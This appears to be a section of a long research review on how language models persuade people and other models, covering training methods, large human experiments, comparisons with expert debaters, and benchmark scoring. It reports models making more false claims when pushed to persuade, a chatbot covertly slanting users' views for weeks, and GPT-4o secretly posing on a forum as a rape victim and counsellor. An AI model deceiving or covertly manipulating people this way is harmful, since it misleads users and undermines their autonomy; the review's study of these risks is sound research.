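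Han and colleagues then trained a small model, the *profile analyser*, to infer the profile from the conversation. They rewarded it for guesses similar in meaning to the true profile. The table gives DeepSeek-v3.2's scores for effect with different profiles. The "wrong profile" was the one least similar to the true profile that they could find in their database.

| What the persuader saw | Debates | Counselling | Requests | Average |
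|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 | 4.47 |
| A wrong profile | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 | 4.56 |
| The trained analyser's guess | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 | 5.05 |
| The true profile | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 | 5.30 |

In the debates, even a wrong profile produced about a third as much gain as the true one, so part of the benefit seems to come from having any particular person in mind, or from the extra planning. In everyday requests, the wrong profile lowered scores, with Qwen3-8B's dropping from 4.12 to 3.02. It makes sense that personal facts matter more when asking someone for a favour than when arguing about a general question.

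The analyser's guesses were not very accurate. In the debates, their similarity to the true profile averaged about 52 out of 100, compared with 47 for the wrong profiles. Han and colleagues suggest that a persuader needs only the few facts relevant to the conversation. In one supporting example, a persuadee mentioned being a lab technician, and the persuader won the debate by separating a metaphor from the literal facts, which suited someone who thinks scientifically.

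### Learning to anticipate objections

Another way to tailor a message is to estimate what the persuadee thinks of the arguments against it. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained small models to do this. Before the conversation, the persuader lists three objections to its claim. During the conversation, a separate classifier estimates how strongly the persuadee agrees with each objection, and the persuader receives these estimates when it writes.

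ToMAP also handles credit differently from TRIP. Training on whole conversations proved difficult, so the researchers rewarded each message separately. After every reply, the persuadee (another language model) rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, and the program combines the ratings into a score S between 0 and 1. If agreement rises, the reward is the share of the remaining distance that the message covered:

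reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

A rise in agreement from 0.375 to 0.5 scores 0.2, which is the gain of 0.125 divided by the 0.625 that remained before full agreement. A rise of the same size from 0.75 to 0.875 scores 0.5, because the researchers assume that the last part of someone's agreement is the hardest to win. If agreement falls, the program divides the drop by the earlier agreement level instead.

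This shows which message led to which reward, but it counts only immediate effects. A question that leaves the persuadee's view unchanged gets no reward, even if the answer determines how the next turn goes. Training therefore teaches ToMAP to guess what the persuadee thinks but gives it little reward for asking. Failing to ask was o3's main weakness in MindGames.

The researchers trained the persuaders against one model, Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them against that model and two others. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in points out of 100, for persuaders based on Qwen2.5-3B. Each side sent three messages per conversation.

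| Persuader | Against Qwen2.5-7B | Against Llama 3.1 8B | Against Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

ToMAP's advantage was largest against the persuadee it had trained with. It did slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning against Llama, and barely better than the untrained model against Phi-4. TRIP was designed to solve a similar problem, in which a persuader that practises on one partner partly learns that partner's habits. But persuaders based on another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved against all three persuadees, so the problem isn't inevitable.

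Information about the persuadee did little to help untrained models. When the researchers gave them the predicted objections and attitudes, GPT-4o's average gain against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.2 to 11.7 points, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 11.4. Asking models to think longer before writing helped about as little. These results seem to conflict with Ψ-Bench, where every model used the profile well, but Ψ-Bench tested mostly newer models and gave them facts about a person instead of estimated attitudes to three objections.

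*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps the final donation as the reward and uses tree search to divide the credit among the persuader's messages. At each point in a simulated conversation, the persuader writes three alternative messages, and the program continues the conversation from each one. A message scores well if many of its continuations end in a donation. Training then compares pairs of these alternatives and makes the persuader more likely to write the higher-scoring message.

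The number of branches grows quickly, so the program keeps only those in which the persuadee's messages sound most positive. This could teach the persuader to avoid drawing out useful objections. A persuadee who voices her distrust sounds negative for a turn or two, but she also tells the persuader what it needs to answer.

### Conversations beyond a few turns

A strategy that works at the start of a conversation may not be the best one later. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade GPT-5 over three rounds. Opening with an explicit logical case and then switching to ordinary narrative worked better in the later rounds than using the logical style throughout.

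Han and colleagues extended the Ψ-Bench debates to six turns for five of the models. The stronger models kept increasing their effect on the persuadee, while the weaker ones levelled off sooner. Scores for tailoring stopped rising before scores for effect did, so the later gains probably came from adding arguments rather than learning more about the person. The smaller models sometimes repeated themselves, which lowered their scores for quality and tailoring but didn't always reduce their effect.

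ToMAP's advantage in longer conversations also seems to come partly from repeating itself less. When Han, Liu and You let the persuaders send ten messages instead of three, the model trained with plain reinforcement learning levelled off and even lost ground, while ToMAP kept gaining and finished 10.6 points ahead. During training, the plain model had increasingly repeated its wording from one message to the next. A list of objections gives a persuader something new to say, which may help even if its estimates of the persuadee's attitudes are poor.

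There is little evidence on still longer conversations. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) traced strategies turn by turn and found that emotional appeals dominated after 23 turns, counting each side's messages as separate turns. Only a small part of its data came from conversations that long, and these may be the ones in which other appeals had already failed.

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of persuasion that continues over years. Its dataset contains 643 conversations about renewing car insurance, with an average of 31 messages each. Language models wrote most of them, and people wrote some of the customers' messages and checked the results. Each of the 60 fictional customers comes back at least once a year from 2015 to 2025, and their lives change in between. For example, losing a job makes a customer more sensitive to price, and a bad experience with a claim reduces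 trust.

The MERIT system keeps notes on what happened in earlier conversations, including how trusting and price-sensitive the customer was, how the customer bargained and which strategies worked. It also keeps a library of explanations. To build it, the persuader wrote three possible replies for each turn in the earlier conversations, and GPT-5 chose the best and explained why it would work on that customer. In a new conversation, MERIT looks up the eight most relevant explanations before each reply.

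A model judge scored the replies for persuasive appeal on a scale from 1 to 5. MERIT raised the score of a small Qwen model from 3.2 to 4.1, and the larger GLM-5.1 from 3.5 to 4.74. However, GLM-5.1 scored 4.68 with only a running summary of the earlier conversations. For a strong model, most of the benefit may come from having any memory of the customer, and very little from keeping separate records of strategies and concessions.

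Removing any one of MERIT's five components reduced the small model's score to between 2.2 and 2.6. Kirti and colleagues take this as evidence that the components depend on one another. But the same model scored 3.2 with no memory, and it's hard to see why a useful memory missing one component would be worse than none, so something else may have gone wrong in the reduced versions. The judge also scored individual replies, and the replies it scores highest may not be the ones that get customers to renew.

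## How language models change people's minds

Knowing who it is talking to helps a persuader a great deal when the persuadee is another language model. With real people it helps much less, yet models change their minds anyway. In what is probably the largest study of the subject, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. (The average of about ten points that Simon describes comes from this study, although he gives the number of participants as more than 42,000.)

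Participants explained their view of a political position in writing and then talked with a model instructed to persuade them to accept it. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion in the usual way, with ratings from 0 to 100 and a control group.

### What made the models more persuasive

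The researchers varied each model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the participant. These are the main results, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A reward model picks the replies (models that anyone can download and retrain) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| A reward model picks the replies (companies' finished models) | 9.8 | 0.63 |
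| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |

The gain from size is less dependable than the table suggests. It was 1.83 points among models to which the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, it was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. What a company does to a model after the initial training seems to matter more than the model's size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, though the two are probably the same size. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

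The researchers also tried to train models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. A *reward model* worked better. This is a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. The persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method helped the companies' finished models less, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

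Tailoring the conversation to the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average gain is about 5 per cent of the untailored effect, compared with 18 per cent in the simulated debates of Ψ-Bench. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In others, they trained the persuader or the reward model on these together with facts such as age, education and party.

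The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds, because the "untailored" models could also respond to everything the participant wrote during the conversation. The small gain therefore doesn't show that responding to the individual is useless. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because different people respond to the same message in much the same way. If an argument about cost works about equally well on a teacher and a farmer, knowing which of them is reading it helps little.

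For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The plainest was just to be as persuasive as possible, and it had an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. Two others did worse than the plain one. In *moral reframing*, the persuader connects its position to the other person's moral values. In *deep canvassing*, it draws out the person's views and listens before it argues.

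The failure of those two instructions is striking because they most resemble what someone good at reading people would do. But the models may have followed them poorly. Listening also takes up some of the conversation's seven exchanges, which leaves less room for arguments.

Conversations changed people's views more than fixed messages did. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved participants' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Part of this advantage may come from quantity, because a model writes far more than 200 words in seven exchanges. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, a single message worked about as well as a conversation, but that message was tailored to a belief the participant had described.

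A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Counting the claims

*Information density* is the number of fact-checkable claims, such as "Rents rose by 9 per cent last year", that a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the claims from every message, 466,769 claims in all. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and their counts agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87). A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim for accuracy, and its scores also agreed well with the fact-checkers'.

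Instructions that led a model to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions must have caused both increases. This doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or serious. The strength of the correlation is also uncertain because there were only eight instructions. It is estimated at 0.77, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99.

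Differences in information density accounted for about 44 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the study, and for 75 per cent among the companies' finished models. Other causes may also have contributed. The reward model, for example, made the downloadable models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest presumably came from which claims the models made or how they worded them.

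When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, the checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. Accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the March version of GPT-4o when it was told to use facts and evidence. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a conversation may well run out of accurate ones.

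The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues partly support this, since telling the model to be accurate made it much less persuasive only when it argued for the false side.

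Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, training and instructions could be. It moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

These experiments compared models with one another, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared models with people, over 18,978 conversations. The first three of its four experiments used ten British policy questions, and every model was instructed to use facts and evidence. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human.

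| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. Of the persuadees who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

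Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the model that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies made much more difference. A model normally replied with 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, those models' estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

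The limits cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Persuadees' ratings of how strong the slowed models' arguments were, and of how much they had learned from them, each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by only 7. Both results suggest that models usually persuade people by supplying more information than a human persuader has time to type.

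The claim counts don't fit this explanation perfectly, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed models went from 37 claims to 12, which had reduced their persuasive effect by about four points. Going from 12 to fewer than five is a similar proportional drop, so one would expect the coached debaters to trail the slowed models by another three or four points, but they were at least as persuasive.

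The expert debaters therefore seem to have persuaded people more with each claim. They may have chosen their claims better or fitted them more closely to what the other person had just said. If so, the debaters were more skilled than the models in roughly the sense that MindGames tests, and lost because the models could say so much more.

People were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

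### From opinions to money

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. According to the later study with debaters, it found that effects on opinion and action can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. If so, the conversation that best changes someone's mind about a policy may not be the best way to get them to sign a petition about it.

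The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* therefore used a different instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 had to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation to Save the Children achieves. It competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Each person they tried to persuade had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

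Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and its donors gave more on average. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on every tactic in the questionnaire, with the largest gap on helping them form a concrete plan to donate. Similarly, in the human conversations in PersuasionForGood, practical information was the strategy associated with more donations. But the researchers point out that people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about their partner highly.

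Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably influenced a new decision about donating.

### Whether stronger reasoners persuaded more

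Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest of the six models in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, was consistently the most persuasive. But a closer comparison casts doubt on whether persuasion improves along with general ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, who discussed either the US minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. It measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side, so its figures aren't directly comparable with points on a 100-point scale.

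Their second experiment, in November 2025, used four models that were then new or nearly new. Each model argued against the participant's existing view, following either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction Hackenburg and colleagues had used, which told models to use facts and evidence.

| Model | Overall effect (percentage points) | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
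| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Grok 4 came last, although it was a strong reasoner for its time and had scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, about twice as much as o3. In the first experiment, in August 2025, it did about as well as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, and both did worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the gaps between models could be due to chance, but Claude's lead over Grok on the minimum wage in the second experiment is too large for that.

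Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. Their models shifted opinion on immigration by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advertisement, whereas an older model in their earlier experiment only matched human campaigning. This is compatible with the finding that the best reasoner within a generation is not the best persuader, because a new generation may persuade better for many reasons, including training that makes replies more pleasant to read. Together, these findings favour the comparison claim, at least among models that are all fairly strong. None of these experiments tested a single model with its reasoning on and off, so they provide no evidence for or against the switch claim.

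### Whether information is the explanation

The results from Chen and colleagues are also the strongest evidence against the idea that models persuade by quantity of information. Averaged across the models, the instruction to use facts and evidence gave no advantage in either experiment. It helped Claude and Grok somewhat, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect and, in the first experiment, reduced GPT-4.1's by about a quarter.

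A model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics. Citing sources and numbers had no link with how much people changed their minds. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link with persuasion, while challenging the person's position was linked to less persuasion. These are only correlations. A model may suggest calling a representative because the person already sounds convinced, and it may challenge people most when they resist.

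This may not contradict the British experiments, because the ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than the number of claims. GPT-5 may also have supplied plenty of information without being told to, in which case the instruction mostly made its writing drier. If that guess is right, more information stops helping at some point, or starts to hurt.

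*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives three possible reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that the particular person responds to. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim, much as padding made some models give in.

The idea about longer lists would best explain how models persuade people without tailoring their messages. Suppose the woman in the charity example would give only if she knew that a small monthly sum pays for a child's vaccinations. A skilled persuader might discover this by asking what she cares about. A model can persuade her without discovering it, by mentioning vaccinations, schoolbooks, clean water, overheads and tax relief in one message. This would also explain how o3 could win in MindGames while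 revealing many facts to people and asking them almost nothing.

If that explanation is right, a profile should help most when a persuader can make only a few claims. Researchers could test this by giving a profile to a model slowed to human speed. If the profile still adds only half a point, long lists probably aren't substituting for knowledge of the person. Researchers could also add true but irrelevant claims, which should have no effect if people need to hear the right argument, but should work nearly as well as relevant ones if people are only impressed by the length of the list. And if a model persuades as well with five claims as with 30 in the same number of words, information can't be the main cause.

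For now, the quantity explanation seems partly right. It explains well why the slowed models lost their lead and why profiles add so little, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's drop, most of the reward model's gain, or the debaters' success with so few claims.

### When nobody is paid to listen

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part and were paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

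Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot had little effect on people who could clearly be persuaded.

The covert conversations may also have spent less time on the policy than the open ones. People mostly use chatbots for other things, so a particular economic policy may come up rarely, and someone who asks about it in passing may not stay on the subject for ten minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a slanted chatbot's overall influence, which is what matters for elections, than about whether covert arguments persuade the people who hear them.

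Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that models' success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience. Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments because the participants have already agreed to pay attention.

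The advertisements are weak evidence for this. An AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message, so it can't answer objections as a model can in conversation. Too many other things also affect an election for a polling error to show what effect the advertisements had, and the Republicans might have done even worse without them.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies. Even if the chatbot won over a fifth of the people who replied, as the open conversation did in the eight-week experiment, it would gain about 35 votes. (Not all of these chatbots were trying to persuade. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns were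 also using them to hear from more voters.)

Simon similarly argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would be a useful but modest saving for a campaign. The estimate is based on an older model, and a more persuasive one should cost less per persuaded voter, but it still couldn't persuade people who never reply.

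Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, puts models' overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and that of a median professional in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). This is compatible with the experiments with debaters because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, attracting attention and influencing whole populations. Linch also gives more weight to impressions of the real world than to experiments, and doubts that a decision about less than a pound is good evidence about larger donations. That doubt is reasonable, because giving away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus is very different from setting up a monthly payment.

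Linch also describes a contrary example, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post replies on the ChangeMyView forum. Its accounts reportedly did better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of users, whereas raters in OpenAI's tests had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. On the forum, the model's false identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, a deception no ethics committee would normally allow. Experiments that follow ethics rules may therefore underestimate what a dishonest persuader could do. However, people who post on ChangeMyView are asking others to change their minds, so the model had their attention from the start.

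Companies that run popular chatbots have less trouble getting people's attention, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The eight-week experiment is the most direct test of this, and its result is reassuring, though it covers only one policy and one way of slanting a chatbot. A campaign could run a similar test fairly simply by sending its chatbot's messages to a random half of its contact list and later surveying both halves, including people who never replied to the messages.

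## How persuasion benchmarks are built

Researchers and developers compare models' persuasive ability with *benchmarks*, which are fixed tests they can run on one model after another. A mathematics benchmark is mostly a list of problems with their answers, but a persuasion benchmark needs someone to persuade, a rule for deciding whether the persuasion worked, and something to compare the result with. The designer's choice of each can change which model ranks highest.

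### The persuadee, the outcome and the comparison

The persuadee can be a person, a language model playing a person, a language model speaking for itself, or a scripted program. Results with people are the most relevant, but no researcher could ethically test whether a model can talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group. A model playing a person, as in Ψ-Bench, can hold thousands of conversations on any subject, though it may not react as a person would. A model speaking for itself is useful for testing whether one AI agent can persuade another. With a scripted program like the one in MindGames, a win shows that the persuader supplied the right facts.

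A benchmark can count persuasion as successful when the persuadee's position shifts on a scale, when the persuadee agrees to a request or gives money, or when a judge rates the message highly. Judge ratings are the easiest to collect because the message doesn't have to be tested on a persuadee, but a highly rated message may not persuade anyone.

A control group shows how many people would agree with a claim without being persuaded. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, 47 per cent of people who had read a piece of propaganda agreed with its main claim, compared with about 24 per cent of people who had read nothing. When the persuadee is a model, designers often leave out the control group and compare the persuaders with one another. They can start every persuader from exactly the same opening message, which is impossible with people. These comparisons are enough to rank the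 persuaders, but they don't show whether even the best one is persuasive.

A benchmark that allows the persuader only one message mainly tests writing. A longer conversation lets the persuader ask questions and answer objections, but it costs more to run and gives both sides more chances to go off topic.

### One set of results, several scores

Suppose four people each rate their support for a policy at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Persuader A moves each of them to 55. Persuader B talks to four other people with the same starting views, moves one to 85 and has no effect on the rest.

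| Score | Persuader A | Persuader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 10 points | 10 points |
| Median shift | 10 points | 0 points |
| People who end above 50 | 4 | 1 |
| People who end above 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of the larger shift, for one random person from each group | 75% | 25% |

A and B are equally persuasive when measured by the mean. In a referendum where everyone above 50 votes yes, A gains four votes and B gains one. But if only people above 80 will volunteer to campaign, B gains one volunteer and A gains none. A is therefore probably the greater concern in political advertising, and B in recruitment to extremist groups.

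The last row pairs each of A's four people with each of B's. A's person moved further in 12 of the 16 pairs, so A looks far better even though the average shifts are identical. This kind of score doesn't measure how much further someone moved. OpenAI has used it to compare its models with human writers.

Some benchmarks also divide the rise in agreement by the gap between the starting score and full agreement, as ToMAP's reward does. This doesn't change how A and B compare, because everybody started at 45, but it can make a large difference when starting scores vary.

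### Reporting agreement turn by turn

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) used this adjustment in a benchmark where language models try to persuade one another. The persuadee first gives its view of a claim, with a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argues for the claim, whatever its own opinion. After each argument, the persuadee replies and gives a new score. At the end, it gives its final opinion in response to a separate request. The persuader can send one message in the short version and four in the long version, but the conversation stops early if the persuadee's score reaches 5.

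The researchers used 961 debatable claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. If the persuadee starts at *s* and finishes at *f*, the conversation's score is

(*f* − *s*) / (5 − *s*) if agreement rises, and (*f* − *s*) / (*s* − 1) if it falls

The score runs from −1 to 1, as these examples show:

| Start | Finish | Score |
|---|---|---|
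| 2 (oppose) | 4 (support) | 0.67 |
| 4 (support) | 5 (completely support) | 1 |
| 3 (neutral) | 2 (oppose) | −0.5 |
| 5 (completely support) | 5 (completely support) | 0 |

A persuader therefore scores higher for making a supporter slightly keener than for turning an opponent into a supporter. Bozdag and colleagues point out that strengthening an existing view is also persuasion, but that doesn't explain why it should count for more. A persuader can also never get a positive score from a persuadee that starts at 5, however good the arguments are.

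These problems with the top of the scale distort comparisons between persuaders less, because each persuadee opens with the same message and score whichever persuader it faces. They matter more for the benchmark's other measure, how easily each model is persuaded. A model that starts at 4 on many claims needs to move only one step on each to look completely persuadable.

In the long conversations, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both scored roughly 30 per cent higher than Claude 3 Haiku. Persuaders usually had most of their influence in their first two messages. How easily a model was persuaded depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini strongly resisted false answers but were much easier to persuade on debatable claims. With one message, GPT-4o was among the harder models to persuade on those claims, but over four messages it became easier to persuade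 than GPT-4o-mini.

Bozdag and colleagues link the success of larger models to their better reasoning, but they didn't measure reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as larger models in the short version. Larger models also differ in knowledge and writing ability, so their success is weak evidence that skill in logical reasoning carries over to persuasive dialogue.

Turn-by-turn scores alone would have counted some persuaders that changed sides as successes. On false claims, average agreement dropped when the persuadee had to state its final opinion. According to Bozdag and colleagues, a strong persuadee sometimes won over a weak persuader during the conversation. The persuadee then reported agreeing with the persuader, which was now saying something true, but rejected the original claim when the final question reminded it of that claim.

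The researchers also checked whether the scores were reliable. Human annotators read 125 of the conversations and agreed 76 per cent of the time with the persuadee's own report of whether it was for, against or neutral. When the researchers asked persuadees for their initial view five more times, most models gave nearly the same answer each time. But that answer matched the score recorded in the benchmark only 16 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, and 57 to 75 per cent of the time for the other models. On a five-point scale, an error of one step in the initial score can change the result a lot.

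As a further check, Bozdag and colleagues compared their results with those of a test that Anthropic ran on people in 2024. In that test, as Noels and colleagues describe it, participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read a short argument and rated the claim again. Claude 3 Opus ranked first, Claude 3 Haiku second and Claude 2 third in both Bozdag and colleagues' results and Anthropic's. The agreement is encouraging, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

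### A contest over $100

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) measures success in money instead of opinions. One model plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and another plays a savvy consumer who has just won $100 in a lottery and wants to keep it. Each sends up to ten messages. The persuader can't see how much money the consumer has left. A third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads each reply and records any new payment.

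A payment counts only if it is immediate and unconditional. "Here is $20" counts as $20, and "make it $30 instead" then adds $10. A promise to pay later counts as nothing, and so does an offer to pay if the fundraiser can prove its claims. Sakhawat and Sadab checked 45 games by hand and found no errors. These rules avoid much of the vagueness of asking a model how far it agrees, but the money is imaginary, so the persuadee loses nothing by paying.

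Eight models played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games. Each model received one rating for persuading and another for resisting, based on the Elo system that chess players use. All ratings start at 1,500. After a game, the persuader's rating changes by

24 × (share of the money taken − share expected)

The persuader's expected share depends on the gap between its rating and the resister's, and is one half when the ratings are equal. A persuader that takes $40 of a possible $100 from an equally rated opponent falls 0.1 short of its expected share and loses 24 × 0.1, or 2.4, points.

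| Model | Persuading | Resisting | Games as persuadee with nothing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1609 | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 1644 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 1620 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 1600 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 1694 | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 1646 | 43% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1357 | 1502 | 6% |
| Qwen3 Next | 1354 | 1550 | 9% |

Every model was rated higher for resisting than for persuading, by 216 points on average. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that keeping money is generally easier than extracting it. But the gap depends on treating half the money as a draw. Persuaders took about $20 per game on average, a fifth of the money, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points under the usual Elo formula. The gap in ratings mostly reflects that average, which a real fundraiser would consider a very good result from the typical lottery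 winner.

Sakhawat and Sadab take the rank correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings as evidence that persuading and resisting are separate abilities. DeepSeek was the best persuader but ranked fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting and ranked fifth at persuading. However, with only eight models, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one, and the linear correlation between the same ratings is 0.63. The tournament therefore can't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

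A persuader's success also depended a great deal on its opponent. These are the average shares that two of the persuaders took from three opponents:

| Persuader | From Mixtral 8×7B | From Grok 4.1 Fast | From GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 31% | 1% |

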